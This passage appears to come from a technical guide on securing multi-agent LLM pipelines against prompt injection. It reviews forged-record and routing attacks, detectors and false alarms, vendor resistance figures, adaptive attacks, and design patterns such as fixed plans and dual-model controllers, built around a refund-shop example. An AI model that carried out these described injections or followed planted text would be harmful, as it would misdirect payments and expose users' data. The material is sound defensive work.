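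Even newer models can be misled by a report that contains no instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among the files that Claude Code and Codex searched to answer a question. Explicit instructions to the agents failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. One set of forgeries fooled Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, but in 75 of 180 when it relied on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read them. When a second copy of Opus 5 did the reading, the forgeries never worked.

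However, a strong model was not always a good judge. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases with no weaker agent involved. The experiment measured wrong answers rather than redirected work, but an orchestrator that accepts a false record may well choose its next agent based on it.

There is less direct evidence on redirection itself. A May 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that researchers had barely studied attacks on orchestrators. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured redirection in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all now superseded, and reported only the highest of the three models' rates for each attack. At those rates, their attacks made the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable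 agent 32 per cent of the time and drew in agents from outside the intended chain 26 per cent of the time.

### Names and labels

Where agents can discover one another, the orchestrator has to choose among them by their descriptions, so an attacker who can publish an agent can also influence the choice by writing it a flattering description. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to pick agents with short names and long, favourable descriptions.

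Labels showing which model an agent runs on may also affect which agent acts. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents, one with a harmful goal. The orchestrator obtained the harmful agent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the model-family labels were truthful, and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. In the paper's printed examples, however, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

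Proving that each label is genuine, the obvious remedy, seemed to make matters worse. In a test with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, verified labels increased the harm score on all three agent systems, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1. A genuine label shows which model an agent uses, but not whether someone has given the agent a harmful goal. Hiding the labels made the orchestrator better at detecting risks but reduced the final harm on only one of the three systems.

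### Fixed routes, open discovery and small teams

These results bear on how much freedom a system should have in choosing its next agent:

| Design | What picks the next agent | What injected text can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routing | Code written in advance | Components already on the route |
| Open discovery | A model, from every discoverable agent | The tools of all those agents |
| Small teams | A model, from one team | The tools of that team |

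Fixed routing prevents an attacker from bringing in another agent, but the attacker can still misuse agents already on the route. AutoGen's round-robin system called its agents in a set order, so a fake error could not change whose turn came next. It still had the highest mean attack success rate in the web-page test, at 77 per cent. The code-running agent got a turn in every cycle, and the attacker only had to influence what it did with that turn.

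Open discovery lets a system handle requests that nobody planned for, but it also let a ticket-sorting agent bring in one that could rewrite records. An injection that enters through one agent can potentially reach every other agent in its team, which means eleven others in a team of twelve but only two in a team of three. For ServiceNow, Costello recommends separating agents that can take privileged actions from relatively harmless ones, so that an attacker gains little by tricking a harmless one. This would have blocked the attack on the confidential ticket, but some tasks require both reading outsiders' text and changing records. For those tasks, supervised mode at least lets the administrator question why categorising one ticket requires copying another.

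ControlValve, a later defence, tries to keep some of the flexibility by setting the permitted routes separately for each task. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), it has a model draw up a graph of permitted agent calls from trusted information before the work begins, and write a rule in ordinary language for each connection. During the run, code checks that each call follows the graph, then a second model judges whether the call's content and context satisfy the rule.

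If the administrator only wants a ticket categorised, the graph needs no connection to the record-management agent, and the first check would stop Costello's attack whatever the ticket contained. If the administrator also wants the ticket updated, the graph needs that connection, and blocking the attack would depend on how strict the rule was and on the second model's judgement. A rule that simply allowed updates to the ticket would let the confidential text through until the task ended.

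## What delimiters, trained resistance and detectors can assure

ControlValve's second check works only if a model judges the call correctly. The same is true of three common measures against prompt injection: marking text as data, training models to rank instructions by their source, and using another model to detect injections. In the refund pipeline, they would sit in different places:

| Measure | Where it sits | What it works on |
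|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | In the summariser's template, around the ticket | The ticket's place in the prompt, whatever the ticket contains |
| Instruction ranking | Inside both models, as a result of training | Everything in the prompt |
| Detector for incoming text | Between the intake code and the summariser | The ticket |
| Detector for actions | Between the decider and the payment code | The proposed refund |

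### Marking text as data

A delimiter is a marker, such as a tag, that software puts before and after text to label it as data. If the marker never changes and the software doesn't check the text for it, a customer can type the closing marker in a ticket, and the rest of the ticket will seem to come from the shop. The software can prevent this by removing the marker from incoming tickets or by choosing a new random marker for each call.

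That stops forgery, but the model still reads the text between the markers, so the false notice in the kettle ticket could influence the summariser even if the markers were perfect. Tags have had mixed results so far. They removed more than two-thirds of the effect of fake scores on a prompt optimizer, but stopped none of the relay or tool-result attacks in the canary study. They are easy enough to add that there is little reason to leave them out.

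### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the rankings that several vendors have published. The model maker's fixed rules come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's prompt and the user's message. Tool results, retrieved documents, subagents' messages and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority.

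By that ranking, the shop's summary has no authority over the decider. But if the decider's template puts the summary and the refund policy in the same message, the model has to work out from the wording which sentences the shop wrote. Compaction can also raise the rank of injected text, because Claude Code and Codex return their summaries as user messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to teach it to resist malicious instructions while still finishing its legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content and are the kind pipelines mostly face. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)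 reports that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. Since the tests of Astra came from the same GPT-Red project as its training, they may overstate how well it would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a model that scores how likely text is to contain an injection. Software blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold, or holds it for review. Some detectors read only the text, while others read the internal activity of the model processing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes detectors called probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs.

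Because attacks are rare, even a good detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe items, and one item in 10,000 is an attack. Among 10,000 items, it will flag about 100 of the 9,999 safe ones and catch 0.95 attacks on average, which makes about 105 false alarms for each attack caught. In general,

false alarms per attack caught = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*)

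where *f* is the share of safe items flagged, *d* the share of attacks caught and *b* the share of items that are attacks. Catching every attack would only reduce the 105 to 100. Cutting wrong flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce it to between 10 and 11.

Attacks may be rarer than that on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, the same detector would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each attack caught. A web-browsing agent would either stop constantly or need a detection threshold so high that it missed more attacks. The shop is better off because one employee could probably review 100 flagged tickets in every 10,000. If the software rejected those tickets automatically, about 100 honest customers would get no answer.

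The 1 per cent rate is also optimistic for harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a customer's request to "ignore my last message and cancel the exchange". Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a detector on two collections of attacks, and it flagged 65.2 per cent of a set of harmless texts with suspicious wording. Adding similar harmless texts to the training data reduced this to 0.6 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on one of the attack collections.

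Detectors did worse against new attacks. Hashmi and colleagues used emails from a public contest that ran in two phases, and trained a model to predict which would get past the contest's defences. They scored it by F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.82 when the training and test emails were randomly mixed, but 0.46 when it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second. A developer who tests a detector on a random sample of old attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will catch new ones. The best of five ready-made detectors averaged an F1 of only 0.216 across several collections at a strict threshold. The team's own system reached 0.406. These were mostly small models, and the detectors that large AI companies run may well be better.

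### Resistance in late 2026

Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the result depends on the task and the attacker:

| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Successes without probes | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, in 38 of 40 | 12.80%, in 36 of 40 |
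| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 | 0.07%, in 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%, in 10 of 110 | 0%, in 0 of 110 |

The safeguards were probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the browser test. The security company Gray Swan built the coding attackers and trained them on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test. Anthropic calls this set-up highly permissive because a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets 200 tries unnoticed. That is fair, but anyone planning to attack a public repository can study its workflow files beforehand.

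In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to catch requests that might help with hacking, and when it flags one, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. It flagged about 64 per cent of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection, though the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, and Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Still, the safeguard against hacking exposed users to prompt injection through the older model, and a developer who looked up only Fable 5.1's own resistance would have missed that risk.

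Gray Swan also runs an independent benchmark of attacks from public contests, covering coding, tool use and computer screens. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Most of Fable 5.1's failures involved computer screens, and none involved ordinary tool use. OpenAI reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

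The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differed. Even one model's score can change when the test does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate on the benchmark as 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The later figure of 4.8 per cent came after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

A newer model isn't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Fable 5.1 in the browser test without safeguards, where attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 110 scenarios. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for playing down a fall in resistance in an earlier release. Figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, ten weeks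 after the September results.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. The attempts can have different targets. At that rate, an attacker who sends one email to 1,000 people with similar assistants would expect about ten successes.

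Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, when it operated a computer through the screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86 per cent after ten tries and close to 100 per cent long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. An average of 17.8 per cent can combine scenarios where attacks succeed easily with others where they almost never do, and repeating an attack helps little in the second kind. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

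The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can learn from each failure. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The attacker moves second* that attacks adapted to a defence can get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Many published tests don't include such attacks. Wang and colleagues found in their survey of attacks on agents that 14 of 37 papers used automated search to improve the attack's wording, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar mismatch in the contest that Hashmi and colleagues studied, where attackers favoured methods that the standard benchmarks underrepresent.

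### When two models share a weakness

Adding a detector to a resistant model should help, but multiplying their error rates won't show how much. The same is true of pipeline stages tested separately. Suppose the model follows 5 per cent of injections and the detector misses 5 per cent. One attack in 400 would get past both if the failures were independent, but one in 20 would if the detector missed exactly the attacks that the model follows.

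Such overlap is likely, because developers train many models on similar text with similar methods. A false refund policy that reads like a routine notice may get past both the decider and the detector. There is good evidence that attacks carry over between models. Anthropic's browser attacks came from tests on Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked on every newer model when the safeguards were off. Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark partly because they worked on several models.

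Results for the stronger coding attacker give a rough check on whether probes and trained resistance work independently. Probes reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent, so about a fifth of the successful attacks remained. If the probes had worked equally well for Sonnet 5, its rate would have fallen from 19.47 to about 4 per cent, but it fell only to 15.76 per cent. The attacks that could succeed against the more resistant model seem to have been largely the ones the probes missed, although the probes may also have differed between the two models.

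Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode, since one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. This is better than running two detectors on the same text, because a harmless-looking notice may still lead to a suspicious payment. But both layers can miss the same attack, as when a refund for a broken kettle looks normal even though the reason given for it was false.

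### What a low rate is worth

These measures stop most common attacks, and a developer can add them without redesigning the pipeline. They also leave the agent free to use what it reads. Wang and colleagues point out that many legitimate tasks depend on outside text, such as following a project's configuration file or choosing an action based on a document's contents. A defence that ignores such text can score well on standard tests but fail at these tasks. In the survey's tests of eight defences, none combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Some that restricted agents' actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent could not do complex tasks.

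The Decoder reported that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser injection, based on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Fable 5.1 with auto mode had no successful attacks in 110. But zero in 110 is still consistent with attacks succeeding in about 3 per cent of similar scenarios, and attackers can look for different ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable".

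A measured rate describes how one version of a system responded to one set of attacks, whereas a rule in ordinary code can exclude an action altogether. If the shop's payment code refuses any refund larger than the original payment, no ticket can produce a larger one, however it is worded. The code could contain a bug, but the shop can find and fix it, and the rule doesn't weaken when a vendor replaces the model. The rule doesn't stop a customer from getting a full refund for a kettle that works. The shop might accept a 0.1 per cent failure rate there, since each failure costs it the price of one kettle. It could not accept the same rate for an agent that can send out the whole customer database, because a single successful attack could expose every customer's data.

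## Fixing the actions before untrusted text is read

A refund limit in the payment code holds regardless of what a ticket contains. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no tools that could corrupt data or reveal secrets. Its output must also be safe for the person or model that receives it, so it can't contain a link that leaks data when clicked or text that manipulates the next model.

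In a blog post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) makes the same worst-case assumption, that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model then produces. The decider in the refund pipeline breaks the principle by reading the summary just before approving a payment.

### Why these designs give up generality

A general-purpose agent needs a wide choice of actions after reading almost any text, because its user might ask for almost anything. If a rule stops the agent from sending money after reading an email, it can no longer pay a bill that arrives by email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. They compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have tried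 for over a decade to make models resist deliberately altered pictures. They conclude that the useful agents developers can already secure are those built for one application.

Models resist attacks much better than they did when the paper appeared in June 2025, but giving up some generality still makes sense where one failure would do serious damage.

The paper describes six patterns. Two of them, the dual-model and code-based designs, keep the planning model away from the untrusted text, and the other four are simpler.

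### Choosing from fixed actions

In the action-selector pattern, a model chooses one of several actions that programmers wrote in advance in response to a request. Code carries out the action and shows the result to the user, but never returns it to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. An action can also have gaps for the model to fill, such as the product name in a database query.

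This blocks any attack hidden in a web page, file or database record, because the model never reads them. The request itself can still lead the model to select the wrong action or fill a gap with the wrong value, either because the user is malicious or because they have pasted in someone else's text. Every action on the list therefore has to be safe for the person making the request. For example, if an action cancels an order, code must check that the order belongs to that customer.

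The chatbot also can't help with a request that nobody anticipated. In one version, software compares each message with a list of approved requests and rejects any that differ too much from those on the list, including reasonable ones.

### Planning before execution

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read the results of its actions, but only after it has committed to a list of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant with access to a calendar and email:

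1. The user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss.
2. The model has read nothing else yet. It plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address.
3. Software fixes the plan.
4. The assistant reads the calendar, writes the email and sends it. It can't add a call or change the recipient.

With a fixed plan, a planted calendar entry can't make the assistant email a stranger or delete a file, but it can still change what the email to the boss says. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such agents, counts an injection as successful if it causes a call outside the plan or corrupts a value that the plan uses, so fixing the plan prevents only the first kind of attack.

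A corrupted value can do as much harm. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test task in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent can predict both calls, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens the file. But if the account number comes from the file, whoever wrote the file decides who gets paid.

*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a looser version of this pattern. A planner that reads only the user's instruction lists the expected actions, and the system compares them with what the agent tries to do. An action that doesn't match can still go ahead if it does not appear malicious. This avoids many false alarms, but the protection then depends partly on judging intent correctly, which a fixed plan was meant to make unnecessary.

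### Processing documents separately

The map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting large computations among many machines, uses a separate model call to read each file. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads the whole folder, an instruction in any file could lead it to send other files elsewhere. In the map-reduce pattern, each call has no tools and returns only "yes" or "no", depending on whether its file is an invoice. A second stage, which may be ordinary code or another model, gathers the files marked "yes" and sends them.

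A malicious file can then affect only its own answer. An attacker could use that answer to get the file sent to the accounts department, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. This protection depends on the second stage receiving only the answers. If a model in that stage opened the files to write a covering email, it would be exposed to the same attack.

One bad answer may still distort a combined result, so the method of combining answers matters. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built a shopping agent that reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for its support for the product and one for its relevance. The agent then uses the median of each score across the reviews. If nine reviews give a product 9 for support and a malicious one gives it 0, the mean falls to 8.1 but the median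 stays at 9. An attacker who can post enough fake reviews can still move the median.

### Removing the user's text before a later call

The context-minimisation pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own request. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. Software then deletes the customer's message, including the text about a discount, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

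The request can still influence the query. For a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have the model select passages and show them to the user word for word. Every sentence then comes from the leaflet, but a manipulated model could leave out the passage about who should not take the drug.

Deleting the message also gives little protection if its contents remain in another form. Willison found this pattern slightly confusing and concluded that it should work if the returned data can't include any of the original text. In the paper's medical chatbot example, a model summarises the patient's symptoms, a database or doctor supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which may repeat an injection. The stricter version deletes the summary too, but then the explanation can't refer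 to anything the patient said.

### The refund pipeline redesigned

The refund shop can combine several of these patterns:

1. Intake code stores the ticket and uses the customer's login to find the order. The price and delivery date come from the shop's records.
2. A model with no tools, and no access to other tickets, reads the ticket and returns one of five categories: damaged, not delivered, wrong item, changed mind or other.
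3. Code checks that the answer exactly matches one of the five. If it doesn't, a member of staff gets the ticket.
4. Code selects the next action from the category and the order record. "Damaged" leads to a refund if the order is recent and the shop has not already refunded it. "Not delivered" starts a check with the courier, "wrong item" and "changed mind" each produce a return label, and "other" goes to staff.
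5. Payment code pays any refund, and the customer gets a message written in advance.

A model no longer reads a summary and decides what to do. Code checks the order, and a false notice that the shop now refunds kettles without checking can't change that.

The notice could still affect the category. A customer who has changed their mind might get the model to return "damaged", which pays out immediately. The code would accept this because "damaged" is a valid answer. Falsely claiming that the kettle was broken could have the same result, so the injection gains the customer little.

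The shop can calculate the most it could lose this way. Suppose it pays at most one automatic refund per order, never more than the customer paid, with a limit of £50 per refund and £1,000 per day across all customers. If the prices of the orders are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

maximum daily loss = min(£1,000, min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, £50) + min(*p*<sub>2</sub>, £50) + …)

where "min" means the smaller of the values in brackets. A customer with one £35 kettle can get at most £35. A group with 100 orders of £60 each could get £50 on each order, or £5,000 in total, but the daily limit stops them at £1,000. If the shop took three days to notice, it would lose up to £3,000.

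The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds, so it doesn't require an estimate of how well the model resists injection. It also assumes that customers can't alter the order records. However, an attacker who uses up the daily limit leaves honest customers waiting until the next day.

### Free text inside a valid format

Developers often ask models to answer in JSON, a standard format of named fields that code can read easily. A schema specifies which fields the answer must have and what kind of value each holds. Constrained decoding lets the model produce only tokens that fit the format, so the result is always valid.

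*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a sample schema for customer emails. The "intent" field must be refund, complaint, question or praise, and "urgency" must be low, medium or high. Two other fields, for the product mentioned and a one-sentence summary, take free text. The summary could state that the shop has stopped checking orders, and the JSON would still be valid. If another model reads that field, the attacker can try to manipulate it just as in the original pipeline. The shop could keep the summary for its staff to read, as long as no model with authority over refunds receives it.

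Even without free text, a valid value can be the wrong one. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents that were only asked for JSON with agents that had to follow a schema. With the schema, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B accepted unsafe orders fell from 13.3 to 8.3 per cent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fell from 15.0 to 14.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are small or older models, and gpt-oss-120b almost never accepted an unsafe order either way. A schema can ensure that a quantity is a whole number, but checking whether the order makes sense requires a separate check against the shop's rules. The paper therefore recommends never letting valid output trigger a transaction directly.

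### How much each format lets through

*Trident* (2026), which describes an agent that can revise its plan after reading untrusted text, measures how much each answer can carry. An answer with *N* possible values has a capacity of log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, whichever value the model returns. Applied to the refund shop, this gives:

| Format | Example | Possible values | Capacity | What an attacker can do |
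|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean (yes or no) | Is the item damaged? | 2 | 1 bit | Change "no" to "yes" |
| Fixed list | One of five categories | 5 | 2.3 bits | Choose the category that pays |
| Number with limits | A refund of 0 to 50 whole pounds | 51 | 5.7 bits | Choose 50 |
| Unrestricted summary | What happened to the kettle | No set number | No set limit | Write false facts or instructions for the next model |

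The capacities add up when a system asks several questions. A Boolean and a five-item list have ten combinations, so an attacker can steer the system in at most ten ways. *Trident* limits its agent's total, including signals such as whether a tool call succeeded. If the limit is *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> courses of action, counting everything the planning model does. A computer has checked the proof of this bound.

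In practice, this limit can be very loose. The median run in one of the paper's tests used 19 to 26 bits on answers alone, depending on the model, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 combinations. The budgets in those runs were too high to block anything, so the protection came from hiding free text, restricting the agent's permissions and asking the user. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, because a single "yes" could release a £50 refund or delete a database, depending on what the code does with it.

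Numbers need limits because a long enough number can encode a sentence. Jacob and colleagues allow any whole number or decimal, reasoning that a number can't express a command, but they limit the length of lists to stop an attacker from spelling out a message for a model to decode. *Trident* is stricter and reveals a number to the planning model only if it has a fixed range.

Short text is a harder case. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing it to a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could invent a function name that reads as a command. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits, far more than any of the restricted formats in the table.

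### What the restrictions cost

Two of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through show what a user gives up. One is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer, for example by moving all tax documents into one folder. With full access to a command line, the assistant could do almost anything, and so could an attacker whose file it read. If it is restricted to a few fixed commands, it never reads the files, so instructions in them cannot affect it, but it also loses most of its ability to recognise a tax document from a vague description.

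A fixed plan keeps more of that ability, but the assistant can't choose a command based on what an earlier one found. It also isn't fully safe. If the plan allows searching for files and moving them, an injection might still get the assistant to find private files and move them to a shared drive. The paper favors a separate model call for each file, with answers limited to yes or no or a set category. At worst, a malicious file then ends up in the wrong folder. This works well for sorting, but some tasks can't be split into independent questions about each file.

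The other application answers questions from a company's databases, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. An unrestricted agent writes a query, reads the results and tries again if something is missing. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the code to analyse the results but never reads the data, so instructions planted in a database record can't reach it. It can still produce a table or chart, but it can't check whether the results answer the question. The user has to catch errors such as a query that leaves out half the year.

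Jacob and colleagues measured this kind of loss in three agents. In each one, a model that read untrusted text could pass only numbers, Booleans and items from fixed lists to the agent that acted:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
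| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

OpenAI has since replaced both models. The restrictions did not measurably reduce performance when a few numbers or time slots contained most of the information the agent needed. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers, but not the written explanation, and it fixed about a third fewer bugs. The team also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked for this agent.

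The zeros are convincing for injected commands, but the study did not count false information as an attack. A malicious bug report could still point the agent to the wrong file. Another model did read the report and returned the number of the repair plan it judged best out of three, so an attacker might also get it to choose the worst.

### When the plan depends on the text

The strongest practical objection is that useful agents often have to change their plans after reading something new. People do ask agents to act on requests in emails, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought this would rarely matter for an email assistant because untrusted text should seldom determine which actions it takes. In an example from *Trident*, a user's manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and several requests, and the user tells the agent to take care of what it asks for, so no one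 can write the full plan without reading the email.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed plan can also break without an attacker, because of an outdated interface or missing software. A programmer looking for a bug can't list in advance all the files they will need to open. The team argue that agents for such tasks must be able to revise both their plans and their permissions. They accept that a model may have to judge some revisions, but want that model to receive only narrow, structured information.

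Older tests largely left out this problem. Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, as needing a change of plan. They wrote 60 new tasks in which the agent learns some of the necessary steps only from what it reads, such as a checkout page that requires it to log in first. CaMeL, a design in which a model writes a fixed program before reading any data, completed none of these tasks with any of four models. A simpler defence that chose the permitted tools in advance completed 2 to 8 per cent. GPT-4o with no defence completed 53 per cent, but 38 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded.

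Every task in that set needs replanning, so the score of zero doesn't mean fixed plans fail at most real work. The same design did better on tasks it could plan in advance. In the tests for *Trident*, CaMeL completed 42 to 46 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack, but only 7 to 9 per cent of a new set in which nearly every task depended on untrusted text. CaMeL's data rules also contributed to the drop. In 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, they blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted text. Both studies mostly used older models, partly because newer ones resist the standard attacks too well to show what a defence adds.

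One compromise is to let new information change the plan, but only through a restricted format. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, tested this with a team of agents, one of them malicious. When an agent fails at its part of the job, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "endpoint access denied". The planner receives that reason and none of the agent's own words. It can then repair the plan using seven kinds of change, and code checks the new plan against the agents' permissions. For comparison, another version let agents explain their failures in free text:

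| Model | Attacks blocked, fixed list | Attacks blocked, free text | Tasks completed, fixed list | Tasks completed, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 75.7% | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.0% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.9% | 72.3% | 41.4% | 51.4% |

The fixed list blocked more attacks on all three models. Its effect on ordinary work is less certain, because there were only 14 tasks, each run five times. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 45 runs with the fixed list and 52 without it. Some of this loss occurred because an agent could report that information was missing but could not pass on what it had learned about where the information was kept.

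False reports still worked. On GPT-5.6 Sol, a malicious agent that claimed to lack an ability got its work reassigned to the agent the attacker wanted in 23 per cent of attempts. An agent that did no work but reported success spoiled the final answer in 34 per cent of attempts. Agents also passed finished work to one another as free text, and most of the remaining attacks came through that text.

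The system in *Trident* gives the planner more information by letting it ask a separate model specific questions about the untrusted text and receive restricted answers. The system completed 54 to 74 per cent of tasks under attack, depending on the model. If the user approved every request for permission, 3 to 5 per cent of attacks succeeded. If the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, none did. But on the 18 tasks where the text determined which actions to take, the system completed only 22 to 41 per cent. Each run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with at most about $0.05 for an agent with no defence.

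In three of the tasks, the user told the agent only where to find its instructions, as in "do what this email says". When every request was approved, attacks on these tasks succeeded 14 to 28 per cent of the time. Because the user has asked the agent to follow the email, no rule about the format of the answers can distinguish a line added by an attacker from the lines the user meant the agent to follow.

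## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Many agents have to move text such as an email address or a summary from one tool to another, and a number or an item from a fixed list can't carry that text. The dual-model design lets agents move it without showing it to the model that chooses the actions.

### Passing text by reference

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed combining two models with a controller, which is ordinary code. The privileged model, or planner, has tools but reads only what the user writes. The quarantined model, or reader, reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller stores each piece of untrusted text as a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

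Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The address moves through the system like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the planner, which asks for the notes.
2. The controller fetches the notes, stores them as `$NOTES` and tells the planner only that name.
3. The planner asks the reader to find Bob's address in `$NOTES`. The controller puts the actual notes into the question before the reader receives it.
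4. The reader returns an address. The controller stores it as `$ADDRESS` without showing it to the planner.
5. The planner has the reader find the document's name in the same way, and the controller fetches the file as `$DOCUMENT`.
6. The planner requests an email to `$ADDRESS` with `$DOCUMENT` attached. The controller fills in the real values and sends it.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, it reaches only the reader model, which can't delete anything. This works as long as the planner never receives the reader's free text. Willison worried that developers would break that rule by accident as they added features. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it made assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

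### Turning the request into a program

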